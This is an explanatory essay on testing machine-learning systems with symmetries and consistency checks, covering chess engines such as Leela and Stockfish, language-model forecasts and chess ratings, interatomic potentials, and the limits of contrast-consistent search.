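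- Recommended moves. Playing the best move shouldn't change the value either, apart from a small drift as the game gets closer to its end. A large change here can also mean that the recommended move was bad.

Leela searched 400 nodes, which are positions in its tree of possible continuations, for each evaluation. The table gives the share of positions whose evaluation changed by more than each amount.

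| Check | Positions | > 0.05 | > 0.1 | > 0.25 | > 0.5 | > 0.75 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Board transformations | 200,000 | 20.2% | 6.1% | 0.6% | 0.09% | 0.02% |
| Recommended moves | 400,000 | 19.5% | 2.6% | 0.2% | 0.03% | 0.01% |
| Forced moves | 400,000 | 6.3% | 0.4% | 0.05% | 0.01% | < 0.01% |
| Side-swapping | 400,000 | 0.4% | 0.07% | 0.01% | < 0.01% | 0% |

Most of the changes were small. A change of more than 0.5 means that at least one evaluation was wrong by more than 0.25, a quarter of the distance between a draw and a win. Board transformations produced changes this large in roughly 180 of the 200,000 positions. Rotating the board or swapping the sides changed the estimated chance of winning by up to 69%. In a position from a master-level game, Leela estimated Black's chance of winning at 68% and recommended a rook move. After that move, its estimate fell to 0% because White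 could then checkmate.

The rates for different checks aren't directly comparable. For board transformations, the researchers took the largest difference over seven transformed versions of each board, which raises the rate. They also generated these positions, giving each player the same four pieces, because positions without pawns are rare in master games. For the other three checks, they used middle-game positions from real games.

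More search made Leela more consistent, though slowly. With a single node, which amounts to no search, its evaluation changed by more than 0.05 after 53.9% of recommended moves and by more than 0.5 after 3.2%. Increasing the search from 400 nodes to 3,200 reduced the number of violations by a factor of 3 to 6.6, depending on the threshold. More search may help less with board transformations. In a sample of 50,000, the share above 0.05 fell from 20.2% with 400 nodes to 15.0% with 1,600, while the same increase in search nearly halved the share for recommended moves, from 19.5% to 10.5%.

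Random sampling is an inefficient way to find rare faults, so Fluri and colleagues also searched with a genetic algorithm. They started with 1,000 random boards and measured how much Leela's evaluation of each changed after a half-turn. The algorithm kept the boards with the largest changes, exchanged pieces between pairs of them, altered the results at random and repeated the process for up to 20 generations. With 1,600 nodes, 0.09% of the boards it examined produced a change above 0.75, compared with 0.01% in random search. One of the two repeat runs found about 0.2%. The gain was limited to large violations, since random search found more boards above 0.05 (15.0% against 8.9%). The genetic algorithm's figures don't estimate how often Leela errs in ordinary play, because it selected boards for their errors.

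The same checks found violations in Stockfish, a rival engine that the researchers set to match Leela's playing strength. The version of Stockfish with a neural network changed its evaluation by more than 0.05 in 25.0% of side swaps, compared with Leela's 0.4%. Fluri and colleagues warn against comparing the two engines directly, because Stockfish more readily rates positions as certain wins or losses, which inflates the changes in its evaluations. But that would hardly explain why Stockfish failed more often on side swaps than on board transformations (7.5%), while Leela did the opposite.

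### Why side-swapping rarely changed Leela's evaluation

Leela's low side-swapping rate probably comes from the way it receives the board. *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* (2024), a study of Leela's network, explains that the input labels pieces as belonging to the player to move or to the opponent, rather than as white or black. The board is also turned so that the player to move always starts from the same side. If a tester swaps the sides and the turn, the network receives nearly identical numbers, so it doesn't have to learn this symmetry.

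*UniMaia* (2026), which builds on Leela's networks, describes the standard input as 112 eight-by-eight grids of numbers, one of which still records whether Black is to move. In the source code of lczerolens, a software library for working with these networks, that grid is the only one that depends on colour alone. Even castling rights are recorded as the player's own and the opponent's, not as White's and Black's. Side-swapping therefore changes one grid in 112, and that change can still affect the network's output.

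This would account for a rate that is low but not zero, provided the network that Fluri and colleagues tested used the standard input. Small differences in the search could also contribute. A tester could separate the two causes by blanking the colour grid in both versions of each position. Any remaining difference would have to come from outside the network. Either way, the 0.4% is poor evidence that Leela learned that the two sides are interchangeable. Rotations and reflections are not built into the input in a comparable way, so the network has to learn them.

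### Forecasts, bail decisions and the effect of prompting

Fluri and colleagues also asked two OpenAI language models, GPT-3.5-turbo and GPT-4, 380 forecasting questions in 1,220 variants. Nobody yet knew the answers. The probabilities that an event will and won't happen should add up to 1, and rewording a question shouldn't change the forecast. Forecasts of the men's 100-metre record shouldn't get slower for later years. Conditional probabilities should obey Bayes' rule, so that P(A given B) × P(B) = P(B given A) × P(A).

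The researchers scored violations from 0 to 1 and called those above 0.2 strong. GPT-4 had strong violations on 10.9% of the negation tests, 12.5% of the rewordings, 16.0% of the sequences over time and 58.8% of the Bayes tests. GPT-3.5-turbo did worse on all four. To find out how much of this was noise, the researchers repeated the rewording experiment but asked the identical question four times. Randomness accounted for less than a fifth of the strong violations.

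In one experiment, GPT-3.5-turbo decided whether to grant bail to 1,560 defendants based on their criminal records. The researchers then made each record better or worse. In 78 cases (5%), the model refused bail on the original record but granted it on a worse one. Another model, trained to predict breaches of the European Convention on Human Rights, gave stable predictions when the researchers reworded a random fact of the case. When they reworded the fact the model weighted most, half of its "no breach" predictions flipped.

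These language models are long out of date, and the rates don't describe current ones. A more lasting question is whether making a model consistent in one respect makes it consistent in others. Fluri and colleagues told the models to write down the opposite of each forecasting question and answer both together. GPT-4's strong negation violations fell from 10.9% to 2.9%, but its rewording violations rose from 12.5% to 17.3% and its Bayes violations from 58.8% to 68.6%. Each increase amounts to only about five questions, so both may be due to chance. GPT-3.5-turbo also improved on negation and got worse on rewording, but its strong Bayes violations fell from 68.6% to 51.0%. The researchers saw no significant change on the Bayes test overall and took the results as a small piece of evidence that consistency on one check doesn't carry over to others. Asking the models to first put each question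 into a standard wording didn't clearly help, even with rewordings.

If this holds more widely, a developer who removes one kind of violation can't assume the other kinds are gone. This doesn't affect the original proof, because each remaining violation still shows an error.

### Language models and rotated chessboards

General-purpose language models have no chess-specific input that could supply a symmetry. They usually read a position as a line of text in Forsyth–Edwards Notation, which lists the pieces row by row from Black's side. In *Beyond Accuracy*, Hu, Cao and colleagues (2025) asked six such models to rate positions without pawns, and the same positions rotated by 180 degrees, in centipawns (hundredths of a pawn). The rotation leaves a position's value unchanged but reverses the order of the pieces in the text.

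The two ratings agreed within 300 centipawns, roughly the value of a knight or bishop, in only 1.6% (DeepSeek Chat) to 10.6% (Grok 4.1 Fast) of the 500 pairs. GPT-5.1 gave ordinary ratings to both positions in 366 pairs, and the two ratings differed by more than 300 centipawns in 352 of them. The average difference across the 366 pairs was 2,531 centipawns, so by the d/2 bound, the worse rating in each pair was off by an average of at least 12 pawns, more than the usual value of a queen.

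Other models failed in ways that a difference between two numbers doesn't capture. Claude Sonnet 4.5 and DeepSeek Chat often gave a score that meant a forced checkmate where Stockfish had found none. Grok 4.1 Fast and Kimi K2 Turbo left at least one position unrated in most pairs. Across the six models, 1,367 rotated positions received no rating, compared with 355 originals. In nearly all of these cases the stated reason was that the position was illegal, although every position was legal, and 818 of the responses referred to a second king that wasn't on the board.

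A model that wrongly calls both the original and the rotated board illegal is wrong twice but doesn't break the symmetry. Hu and colleagues count such a pair as unanswered, so the 10.6% is the share of pairs that came out right as pairs, and not all of the other 89.4% are symmetry violations. Average differences can mislead even more because they cover only pairs with two ordinary ratings. For DeepSeek Chat, that was 32 of 500 pairs, so the average leaves out most of the model's failures.

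The study also has a weakness in its premise, because 223 of the 500 pairs weren't strictly equivalent. In those pairs, the original position allowed castling later in the game and the rotated one did not. The researchers kept only pairs that Stockfish rated within 80 centipawns of each other. Stockfish isn't perfectly consistent itself at shallow depth, though a replication that Hu and colleagues cite found it much more consistent with deeper search. If its ratings are a fair guide, the castling problem weakens the result but doesn't overturn it, because a gap of 300 centipawns in one of these pairs still implies an error of at least (300 − 80)/2 = 110 centipawns.

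The choice of models also limits the study. Hu and colleagues ran them in November 2025, newer models have since replaced them, and five of the six answered without any reasoning steps. They also gave each model each position only once, so the study has no noise floor. The proof that a given answer was wrong still holds, but the study doesn't show whether the model would give the same wrong answer again.

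Hu and colleagues also tried left-right reflection, side-swapping and describing the position in ordinary sentences, and violations were less common with these changes. Among pairs with two ordinary ratings, between 13.0% and 40.9% differed by more than 300 centipawns, depending on the model. When rotation was excluded, ranking the six models by consistency gave the same order as ranking them by agreement with Stockfish, except that the top two changed places. This gives some support for using consistency as a substitute for an answer key, but six models are too few to establish this in general.

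### When the relation is only approximately true

In chess, a tester can state the symmetry exactly and compare two numbers, but both steps involve judgement in ordinary language. Cho, Ruberto and Terragni (2025) report the largest test of the method on language in *Metamorphic Testing of Large Language Models for Natural Language Processing*. They collected 191 metamorphic relations from 44 papers and built 36 of them into a tool called LLMorph, which changes an input, for example by rewording it or adding typing errors, and compares the model's answers. They applied it to GPT-4, Llama 3 and Hermes 2 on four tasks: answering questions about a text, deciding whether one sentence follows from another, rating sentiment and identifying how two things in a text are related.

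*LLMORPH* (2025), Cho and colleagues' paper on the tool, describes a violation by GPT-4o. The model received a text stating that the area where a glacier forms is called a cirque, and had to name geological features formed by glaciers or answer "unknown". It answered "unknown", which is correct because the text doesn't name any. After the tool added extra spaces to the text, the model answered "cirque".

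The full experiment included 561,267 tests, with an average failure rate of 18%. The rate ranged from 0% for some relations to 80% for one that swapped the two parties in a one-way relationship, such as parent and child, which should reverse the answer. The failure rate was 14% for GPT-4, 18% for Llama 3 and 21% for Hermes 2.

Cho and colleagues then inspected more than 900 violations by hand and judged about 62% to be real faults and the rest false alarms. The share of false alarms ranged from 0% to 70%, depending on the relation and task. The researchers drew equal numbers of violations from each combination of model, task and relation, so rare kinds of violation count as much as common ones, and 62% isn't necessarily the share of real faults among all violations.

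The most common cause of false alarms was changing the input in a way that altered its meaning. One relation introduces spelling mistakes, and it changed "capital" to "apitpul" in "What is the capital of Chile?", which a reader might well not understand. Others came from comparing the answers. LLMorph uses a small language model to judge whether two answers mean the same thing, and that model sometimes failed to match "unknown" with another phrase that meant the same. Some questions also had several correct answers. Charles II was both the son and the successor of Charles I, so a model that gives one answer and then the other has made no mistake.

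None of this contradicts the d/2 argument, which assumes that the two inputs share one right answer and that the outputs really conflict. Cho and colleagues compare their relations with the rule that x² = (−x)², which can't produce a false alarm because both assumptions hold exactly. A relation can also be exact for one kind of output and only approximate for another. Zheng and colleagues give the example that changing "The movie is good" to "The movie is excellent" should leave the sentiment label positive. That is reasonable if the only labels are positive, neutral and negative, but if the model gives a score, "excellent" should raise it. Cho and colleagues point out the same problem with replacing "great" with "superb".

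Repeating the tests doesn't remove these false alarms. The researchers reran all 99,099 violations nine more times, and 62% appeared in at least six of the ten runs, so most weren't due to chance in sampling. But false alarms caused by a bad change to the input also recur, because a misspelling that makes a question unintelligible does so in every run. Of these false alarms, 46% appeared in all ten runs, compared with 28% of violations overall.

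In a comparison with labelled data, the model answered the original input correctly but broke the relation in about 11% of the tests. Checking the original answer alone would have missed these violations. In about 27% of the tests, the original answer was wrong but the relation held, so a test that finds no violation is weaker evidence than one that does.

### An error without a named cause

When the symmetry is exact and the outputs are comparable, a broken symmetry does prove an error. Each time a rotation changed Leela's evaluation, at least one of the two evaluations was wrong, whatever the cause. But the broken symmetry doesn't show what caused the error or whether it is worth acting on. Terragni observes that a failing test in ordinary software points to a place in the code where an engineer can find and fix the bug. In software built on a language model, the cause may lie in billions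 of parameters and in training data that the tester has never seen.

Hu and colleagues ran into this problem with their rotated boards. They suspect the models learned to parse chess notation in its usual order, with Black's home row first, and couldn't parse it in reverse, which would make the failures an encoding artifact. But they built the positions by deleting the pawns from randomly played games, and the models may have done badly partly because such positions are strange. Either explanation could account for a gap of 2,500 centipawns, and the researchers couldn't distinguish them by examining how the models represented the board because they had access only to the models' answers.

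## The view that many broken symmetries are harmless

Some researchers accept that a symmetry violation proves an error but doubt that the error usually deserves attention. A violation can arise without a spurious feature or an unintended goal, for instance when a program stops searching early or a model is too small to treat all symmetric versions of an input alike. It can also be much smaller than the model's other errors. The evidence for this view comes mainly from a chess engine, a theorem about limited capacity, and simulations of atoms.

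### Stockfish and the order of moves

Méndez, Benito Parejo and Núñez García (2023) built a metamorphic testing tool for chess engines and ran it on more than 40,000 positions. They mainly tested Stockfish 15, then the latest version, at a search depth of 10 plies (a ply is one player's turn). The relations included left-right reflection, side-swapping and the rule that replacing a piece with a better one shouldn't lower the evaluation. Stockfish deviated from all of them, and the researchers concluded that their tool could identify real issues in the engine.

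Martin, Khelladi and colleagues (2025), in *Re-evaluating Metamorphic Testing of Chess Engines*, reran the study with the original code and got nearly the same results. Both studies compare two evaluations, x and y, in centipawns, and count a violation only if the difference exceeds an absolute threshold ε and a relative threshold δ:

|x − y| > ε and |x − y| / (|x| + |y|) > δ

The relative threshold filters out differences that wouldn't matter to a player. A change from 1,000 to 1,100 centipawns has a relative difference of 0.05, and the player is winning either way. A change from 50 to 150 has a relative difference of 0.5 and turns a slight edge into a comfortable one. Under side-swapping at depth 10, 30.9% of positions were violations with ε = 10 and δ = 0.05, and 10.5% were violations even with the loosest thresholds, ε = 100 and δ = 0.5. Stockfish running in a single thread always gives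 the same evaluation for the same position and depth, so these violations weren't sampling noise.

Martin and colleagues doubted that depth 10 was a fair test. They interviewed four titled players, who all said it was too shallow for any use. Some of them normally analyse to depth 25 or 30. But deeper search alone didn't remove the violations. On the original positions, searching to depth 15 or 20 raised the share of side-swapping violations by an average of 6.9 percentage points across the thresholds and lowered the share of reflection violations by only 1.9 points.

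The choice of positions mattered more. Many of the original positions were endgames, checkmate puzzles or random arrangements of pieces. On the roughly 600 that came from real games, side-swapping produced violations in about 1% of cases at the loosest thresholds, instead of 10%. Searching these positions to depth 20 then lowered the share by an average of 7.7 points across the thresholds. In a new set of 21,000 positions from Lichess, an online chess site, reflection at depth 20 produced violations in 3.4% of cases on average, and in almost none when ε was above 30 centipawns. So deeper search made Stockfish more consistent on ordinary positions but not on strange ones. This makes Stockfish a slightly weaker check on Hu and colleagues' rotated boards, which were also strange.

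Violations also appeared and disappeared as search depth changed. In a position from a game by Magnus Carlsen, Stockfish at depth 20 put White ahead by 0.66 pawns. After side-swapping, it put Black ahead by 2.17, a decisive advantage. That difference exceeds even the loosest thresholds, yet the two evaluations roughly agreed at depths 19 and 21 and at every depth from 25 to 30. Martin and colleagues let Stockfish search 200 real positions for up to 15 minutes each, with no depth limit, and always found a depth beyond which the violations stopped.

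They traced many of the differences to the order in which Stockfish examines moves. The engine lists the legal moves in an arbitrary order, and transforming the board changes that order. The order matters because Stockfish doesn't examine every continuation. Once it has found a good move, it abandons alternatives that already look worse, and it uses rough early estimates to choose where to look next. It may therefore explore different continuations in two equivalent positions and return different values, though more search corrects more of the early estimates.

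To test this explanation, the researchers edited Stockfish's source code to make two versions. One sorted the legal moves by a numerical code. The other mapped each move back through the symmetry before sorting, so that the searches of a position and its transformed copy started from corresponding lists. The table shows how often this reduced an existing difference to exactly zero.

| Positions | Depth | Side-swapping | Reflection |
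|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 10 | 95.4% | 95.4% |
| Random | 20 | 10.0% | 9.7% |
| Lichess | 10 | 64.5% | 67.8% |
| Lichess | 20 | 4.9% | 5.4% |

Martin and colleagues concluded that the behaviour is "not a bug, but a feature" of the way modern engines search. A patch could make the move order symmetric, but it would slow the engine down without making it play better. The evidence for their conclusion is strong at depth 10, where changing only the move order removed most of the differences. It is weaker at depth 20, where move order explains only about half of the cases, even if those with a remaining difference of less than 0.4 pawns count as explained.

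The largest differences at depth 20 arose when Stockfish found a forced checkmate in one version of a position and missed it in the other. This happened in more than 3% of the random positions and 0.4% of those from Lichess. Matching the move order fixed about 45% of these cases in the random positions and about 60% in the Lichess positions, and the researchers couldn't explain the rest.

### When a model is too small to be symmetric

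More search can remove a violation of this kind, but some violations would remain even after perfect training. Chlon and Chlon (2026) prove in *Symmetry Breaking Is the Price of Finite Capacity* that when a model's capacity is limited, every optimal model may break a symmetry of the task, even with unlimited, perfectly symmetric data.

Their simplest example is the cosine of the angle between two directions in space. If x and y are vectors of length 1, the cosine is a sum of three products:

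x · y = x₁y₁ + x₂y₂ + x₃y₃

The dot product of two vectors doesn't change when both are rotated together. A model that can compute only two products can do no better than x₁y₁ + x₂y₂, or the same formula in rotated coordinates. Suppose it uses x₁y₁ + x₂y₂. If both inputs are unit vectors along the first axis, it outputs 1, which is correct. If both point along the third axis, it outputs 0, but the correct answer is 1. A rotation turns the first pair into the second, so the model has broken the symmetry.

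A rotation-invariant model with two products does worse than the broken model. It has to treat the three axes alike, and two products can't cover all three, so it can only output a constant. The best constant is 0, and its mean squared error is the mean square of the cosine, which is 1/3 for random directions. Each product contributes 1/9 to that, so the broken model, which leaves out one product, has a mean squared error of 1/9, two-thirds less.

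Symmetrisation doesn't avoid the limit. Averaging the broken model over all rotations gives two-thirds of the true cosine, which is symmetric and has an even smaller error of 1/27. But computing that average directly takes three products again.

The general theorem splits the right answer into independent components, such as the three products, and gives the model k units that can each carry one component. The symmetry groups the components into blocks of equal strength, and a symmetric model must use a whole block or none of it. Call a component's contribution to the mean square of the answer its signal. Then:

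- U_k is the total signal of the k strongest components.
- I_k is the total signal of the best set of whole blocks that fits into k units.

If S is the signal of all the components together, the best model has a mean squared error of S − U_k and the best symmetric model has S − I_k. Chlon and Chlon assume that the labels contain normally distributed noise with variance σ². In that case the log loss, a standard penalty for assigning low probability to the right answer, grows by the squared error divided by 2σ². Subtracting one model's loss from the other's gives the price of staying symmetric:

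price = (U_k − I_k) / (2σ²)

For the cosine with two products, U₂ is 2/9 and I₂ is 0, so the penalty for symmetry is 1/(9σ²). Another example has blocks of 1, 3, 5 and 7 components. Each component has a signal of 1 in the first block, 0.64 in the second and 0.36 in the third. With six units, the best model uses the first two blocks and two components of the third, so U₆ = 1 + 3 × 0.64 + 2 × 0.36 = 3.64. The best symmetric model uses the first two blocks and leaves two units idle, so I₆ = 2.92. The penalty is 0.72/(2σ²), or 0.36/σ². With four or nine units, the strongest components form whole blocks, so the penalty is zero.

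### Attention heads and a test for this cause

The same limit applies to attention heads, the parts of a transformer that score how relevant one token is to another. To compare two tokens, a head represents each by k numbers, multiplies the two lists entry by entry and adds up the results. The comparison can have only k components, however much computation comes before it.

Chlon and Chlon trained small heads on pairs of random directions in space, with a target score that depended only on the angle between them. Before training, they recorded the prediction that only heads with k = 1, 4, 9 and 16 would be symmetric. They measured rotation sensitivity, the mean squared change in the score after a random rotation of both directions. It was between 0.002 and 0.007 at the four predicted sizes and between 0.20 and 0.87 at the other sizes up to 20. The measured values typically differed from the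 predicted ones by 0.004.

These heads learned the scores directly, but a real attention head converts its scores into weights that add up to 1. The constant block then uses none of the head's capacity, and the predicted symmetric sizes become 3, 8 and 15. When the target spread its weight almost evenly over 64 tokens, the head with k = 8 was symmetric, as predicted, and heads of neighbouring sizes were not. When the target concentrated its weight on fewer tokens, the head with k = 8 broke the symmetry, contrary to the prediction, and did better than the best head built from whole blocks, with a KL divergence from the target of 0.208 against 0.259. Broken heads did better at 16 of the 20 sizes. At k = 10 the broken head did worse than the symmetric one (0.150 against 0.138), so limited capacity does not justify the broken symmetry at that size.

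Chlon and Chlon turn these results into a procedure for deciding whether limited capacity explains a violation:

1. State exactly how the symmetry acts, and check that the data respect it.
2. Find the narrowest point at which the model compares two items, such as the head dimension.
3. Work out the block sizes, from theory or from groups of equally strong components in the target.
4. Measure how much the output changes under random symmetry transformations.
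5. Train models with different budgets, and see whether the asymmetry nearly vanishes where whole blocks fit.
6. Fit the best symmetric model at each budget and compare its loss with the trained model's.
7. If useful, measure how much of each block the trained model uses.

In Step 6, a lower loss for the broken model means that limited capacity explains its asymmetry, while a higher loss means that training ended at a poor solution. Limited capacity alone also doesn't favor any particular axis, so if every repeated training run neglects the same one, the tester should suspect the data, the architecture or the training algorithm. In the experiments, the three heads with k = 2 did single out similar axes, but three runs are too few to rule out chance.

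The theorem concerns comparisons between two items, not small models in general. A network that scores one item at a time can sometimes compute an invariant with few units (a single unit can compute a vector's length, for example), so the theorem doesn't show that a small noughts-and-crosses network has to treat rotated boards differently. In a deep transformer, earlier layers may also be able to route information around the narrow point. The experiments used only small networks and one family of artificial targets.

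For directions in ordinary space, the effect is probably minor at realistic sizes. A head with 64 or 128 dimensions can fit so many whole blocks that any it cuts usually carry little signal. But blocks grow quickly in other settings. If a head has to recognise whether two tokens are identical in a vocabulary of 50,000 equally common tokens, everything except the constant falls into one block of 49,999 components. Any useful head of ordinary size must represent some of those tokens better than others, and which ones it favours is arbitrary. Tokens in real vocabularies have very unequal frequencies, so this example only illustrates the scale.

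### Models of atoms that learned to rotate

A violation may be too small to matter even when nobody can remove it. Atomistic simulation is the best place to check this. In this field, neural networks called interatomic potentials replace slow quantum-mechanical calculations of the energy of a group of atoms and the forces on them. Rotating the group should not change the predicted energy, and the predicted forces should rotate with the group. Several studies use the Point-Edge Transformer (PET), which has no built-in rotational symmetry and learns it from randomly rotated training examples.

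In *Probing the effects of broken symmetries in machine learning*, Langer, Pozdnyakov and Ceriotti (2024) trained PET on 1,593 configurations of bulk water and looked for physical consequences of its broken symmetry. They found some in simulations of a single water molecule in a vacuum, which is very different from the training data. The model predicted a false torque, so the molecule's axis of rotation slowly drifted although nothing was acting on it. The molecule was also slightly more likely to be in some orientations than others. Averaging the predictions over 36 rotations and reflections greatly slowed the drift and reduced the orientation bias to the level of statistical noise.

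In simulations of liquid water, the same model showed almost no preferred orientation. The averaging made essentially no difference to the liquid's structure or to how fast its molecules moved and turned. Ice was a harder test, because the structures that Langer and colleagues compared differ in energy by only 0.3 meV (thousandths of an electronvolt) per molecule. Imperfect symmetry changed these differences by about 0.02 meV.

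Later studies measured the violation against the model's total error. In *How unconstrained machine-learning models learn physical symmetries*, Domina, Abbott and colleagues (2026) tested a PET model trained on a very diverse set of materials. The median ratio of symmetry error to total error was 10% for energies, 31% for forces and 26% for stresses. The 2% that Shen and colleagues reported for other molecular models is a share of the squared error and corresponds to a ratio of about 14%.

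A symmetry error that is small on average can still have a large effect in a special case. Bigi, Pegolo and colleagues (2026), in *Pushing the limits of unconstrained machine-learned interatomic potentials*, trained a PET model with 730 million parameters that roughly matched the best equivariant models on a materials benchmark. They then used it to relax titanium crystals, which means moving the atoms until the forces on them vanish. Titanium has a cubic structure that is stable at high temperatures but not in this kind of calculation. With an exactly symmetric model, the crystal stays in that structure anyway because the forces cancel. With the PET model, a slight asymmetry was enough to make the crystal deform into a quite different structure.

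Bigi and colleagues consider such deformations mostly benign and possibly useful, since they lead away from unstable structures. But someone who wanted to study the cubic structure would end up with the wrong crystal. The researchers also relaxed 256,963 other structures. With a strict tolerance of 0.01 ångström, 70% kept their original symmetry, and with a looser tolerance of 0.1 ångström, 88% did. With a faster version of the model, which predicts forces directly instead of deriving them from the energy, only 16% kept their symmetry at the strict tolerance and 81% at the looser one. Some of the losses may come from genuine instabilities like titanium's.

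Abbott, Pegolo and colleagues (2026) extended the comparison to other quantities in *Unconstrained learning of equivariant atomistic properties*. They used PET to predict a molecule's electron density, then used that density to calculate the molecule's energy and its dipole moment, a measure of how unevenly its charge is spread. Rotating the molecule changed the energy by no more than the numerical noise of the calculation. It changed the dipole by 0.02 to 0.05 debye, up to about half of the model's error on molecules like those in its training data. The energy is at a minimum when the density is correct, so small errors in the density barely affect it, just as a small step from the bottom of a valley barely changes one's height. The dipole, however, changes in proportion to the density error.

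Broken symmetry affected detailed angular patterns in the density most. For the finest patterns that Abbott and colleagues examined, the symmetry error remained at least half as large as the rest of the error, even in the biggest model. The predicted infrared and Raman spectra, which show how molecules vibrate, mostly matched the reference spectra closely.

None of this necessarily applies to other symmetries. Bigi and colleagues estimate that a model needs about 20,000 rotated copies of an atom's surroundings to learn rotations, which is feasible with large datasets. Learning that 30 neighbouring atoms are interchangeable would take 30 factorial copies, which is impossible, so developers build that symmetry into the model.

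### A violation as a warning sign

A few of the predicted spectra were poor, and Abbott and colleagues tested whether imperfect symmetry was the cause. If it was, averaging the predictions over many orientations should have improved them. Averaging appreciably improved the prediction for only one of these molecules. For another, tetrafluoroaniline, the match with the reference ranged from 0.80 to 0.99 (1 being perfect) depending on the molecule's orientation, yet the averaged prediction was no closer to the reference than the original. They concluded that the failures came from gaps in the training data and that the asymmetry was a symptom of those gaps.

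This supports the view that the asymmetry itself did little harm. But the poor spectra depended much more on orientation than the good ones did. Within the poor infrared spectra, the strong peak with the largest error was among the three most orientation-sensitive peaks in 44 of 61 cases, compared with 14 expected by chance. An auditor without reference data could use sensitivity to orientation to decide which predictions to distrust.

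*Learning Inter-Atomic Potentials without Explicit Equivariance* (2025) also reports that models with smaller symmetry errors in their internal representations predict energies and forces more accurately, and concludes that poor symmetry directly limits the accuracy of the energies. The correlation alone can't establish this, because a generally better model may do better on both measures. The averaging experiment is better evidence about cause because most of the error remained after it removed the asymmetry, but it tested only spectra.

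### Errors that remain errors

Critics of the harmless view can accept all of these explanations and still object that when two outputs should match but don't, at least one is wrong by half the difference or more. When Stockfish finds a forced checkmate in one position and misses it in the mirror image, an arbitrary move order may explain the failure, but anyone relying on the second evaluation will still miss the win. Martin and colleagues show that such cases are rare in real games at the depths players use. That is a good reason for Stockfish's developers to leave the code alone, but it is less reassuring to someone who has to use a system at a fixed depth or on unusual inputs.

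Small errors can also add up. Hänseroth and Dreßler (2026), in *Reference-free certification of machine-learning interatomic potentials*, argue that average error on a fixed test set hides faults that affect whether a long simulation can be trusted. One example is a shear stress that a crystal's symmetry forbids. Even a slight stress of this kind acts in the same direction at every step and gradually skews the crystal's angles. They scored 64 pretrained potentials on 14 checks, some for symmetry and others for physical laws such as the conservation of energy. Models with similar reported accuracy scored very differently. After fine-tuning, one model had smaller errors against reference data, but its predicted energies had become so irregular that simulations failed.

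Users can deal with some of these errors easily. Bigi and colleagues recommend rotating the atoms at random before each step of a simulation, so that the errors don't all push the same way. Langer and colleagues found that this removed preferred orientations from liquid water and added only a little noise, which a standard temperature control absorbed. But users have to know about an asymmetry before they can take such a precaution, which is a reason to test even when most violations are harmless.

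The view that many broken symmetries are harmless is weakest where equal treatment is part of the task. Chlon and Chlon allow for this when they advise leaving a model with a broken symmetry alone unless consistent answers to equivalent inputs matter more than its lower loss. In hiring, consistency often matters more. Suppose a model compares two equally qualified applicants and prefers whichever file comes first. This need not involve a spurious feature or an unintended goal, and the advantage may even out over many pairs, but the applicant whose file came second still loses the interview for a reason unrelated to the application.

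## The view that passing a symmetry test shows little

Passing a symmetry test may show little about whether a model is correct, for reasons separate from the argument that many broken symmetries are harmless. A model that passes n random tests could still have a failure rate of about 3/n, and a guided search can find violations that random tests miss. The main argument applies even to a model that never breaks the symmetry. Every correct model must respect the symmetry, but a great many incorrect models do too.

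In noughts and crosses, a symmetric value network can give each of the game's 765 orbits a value of −1, 0 or 1 independently of the others. There are therefore 3⁷⁶⁵, or about 10³⁶⁵, symmetric ways to value the game, and only one is right. Without the symmetry, the 5,478 legal positions would allow about 10²⁶¹⁴ ways, so requiring symmetry excludes nearly all the candidates but leaves far too many to identify the correct one. When a symmetric network is wrong about a position, it makes the same error on every position in that orbit, so a symmetry test can't detect it. Cho and colleagues found many such errors in language models.

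### A watermark in either corner

Suppose a developer trains a classifier to tell dogs from cats, and most of the dog photographs come from a website that stamps a small round logo in the bottom-left corner. The classifier learns to look for the logo, which is a spurious feature. To keep the numbers simple, say that it computes the score

s(x) = 4L(x) − 1

and answers "dog" if the score is above zero. L(x) is 1 if the photograph has a logo in the left corner and 0 otherwise. A flip test exposes the fault on any photograph with a logo on the left, because the original scores 3 and its mirror image scores −1.

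The developer then symmetrises the classifier by averaging each photograph's score with that of its mirror image. If R(x) is 1 when there is a logo in the right corner, the new score is

s̄(x) = ½[s(x) + s(flipped x)] = 2L(x) + 2R(x) − 1

| Photograph | Original score | Symmetrised score |
|---|---|---|
| Dog, logo on the left | 3 (dog) | 1 (dog) |
| Dog, no logo | −1 (cat) | −1 (cat) |
| Cat, no logo | −1 (cat) | −1 (cat) |
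| Cat, logo on the left | 3 (dog) | 1 (dog) |
| Cat, logo on the right | −1 (cat) | 1 (dog) |

The new classifier passes every flip test because, by construction, it gives a photograph and its mirror image the same score. It still relies on the logo, now in both corners. It also misclassifies the cat in the last row, which the original classifier got right. If the correct score for a cat is −1, symmetrisation cuts the average squared error on the last two rows from 8 to 4 but raises the number of wrong answers from one to two.

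A classifier that relied on a logo in the middle of the bottom edge would have passed the flip test from the start, because flipping the photograph leaves the logo in place. A symmetry test can detect reliance on a spurious feature only if the transformation changes that feature. Pasting the logo onto photographs of cats would expose all of these classifiers, but the tester would first have to suspect the logo.

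### Consistency does not single out the truth

A method called contrast-consistent search relied on a symmetry to do more than test a model. *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision* (2022) introduced it as a way to find out what a language model represents internally as true, without any labelled examples. The method turns a question such as "Are cats mammals?" into two texts, one ending in "Yes" and one in "No", and records the model's internal activations for each. It then trains a probe, a small classifier that reads the activations and outputs the probability that a text is true. Swapping "Yes" for "No" should turn a probability p into 1 − p, which is an equivariance condition. The probe's loss for each question is

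loss = [p(yes) − (1 − p(no))]² + min{p(yes), p(no)}²

The first term is zero when the two probabilities add up to 1. The second term prevents the probe from outputting 0.5 for everything. The idea was that truth satisfies this condition and that few other features in a language model are likely to.

Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023), in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery*, proved that a probe can reach the lowest possible loss by tracking any yes-or-no feature of a question. For example, let h be 1 if the question has an even number of letters and 0 if odd. A probe that outputs h for the "Yes" text and 1 − h for the "No" text has a first term of [h − (1 − (1 − h))]² = 0 and a second term of min{h, 1 − h}² = 0. Its loss is therefore zero, though it tracks only whether the number of letters is even. They also proved that, once a small bias in the formula is corrected,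 anyone can change an existing probe's answers on any chosen set of questions without changing its loss.

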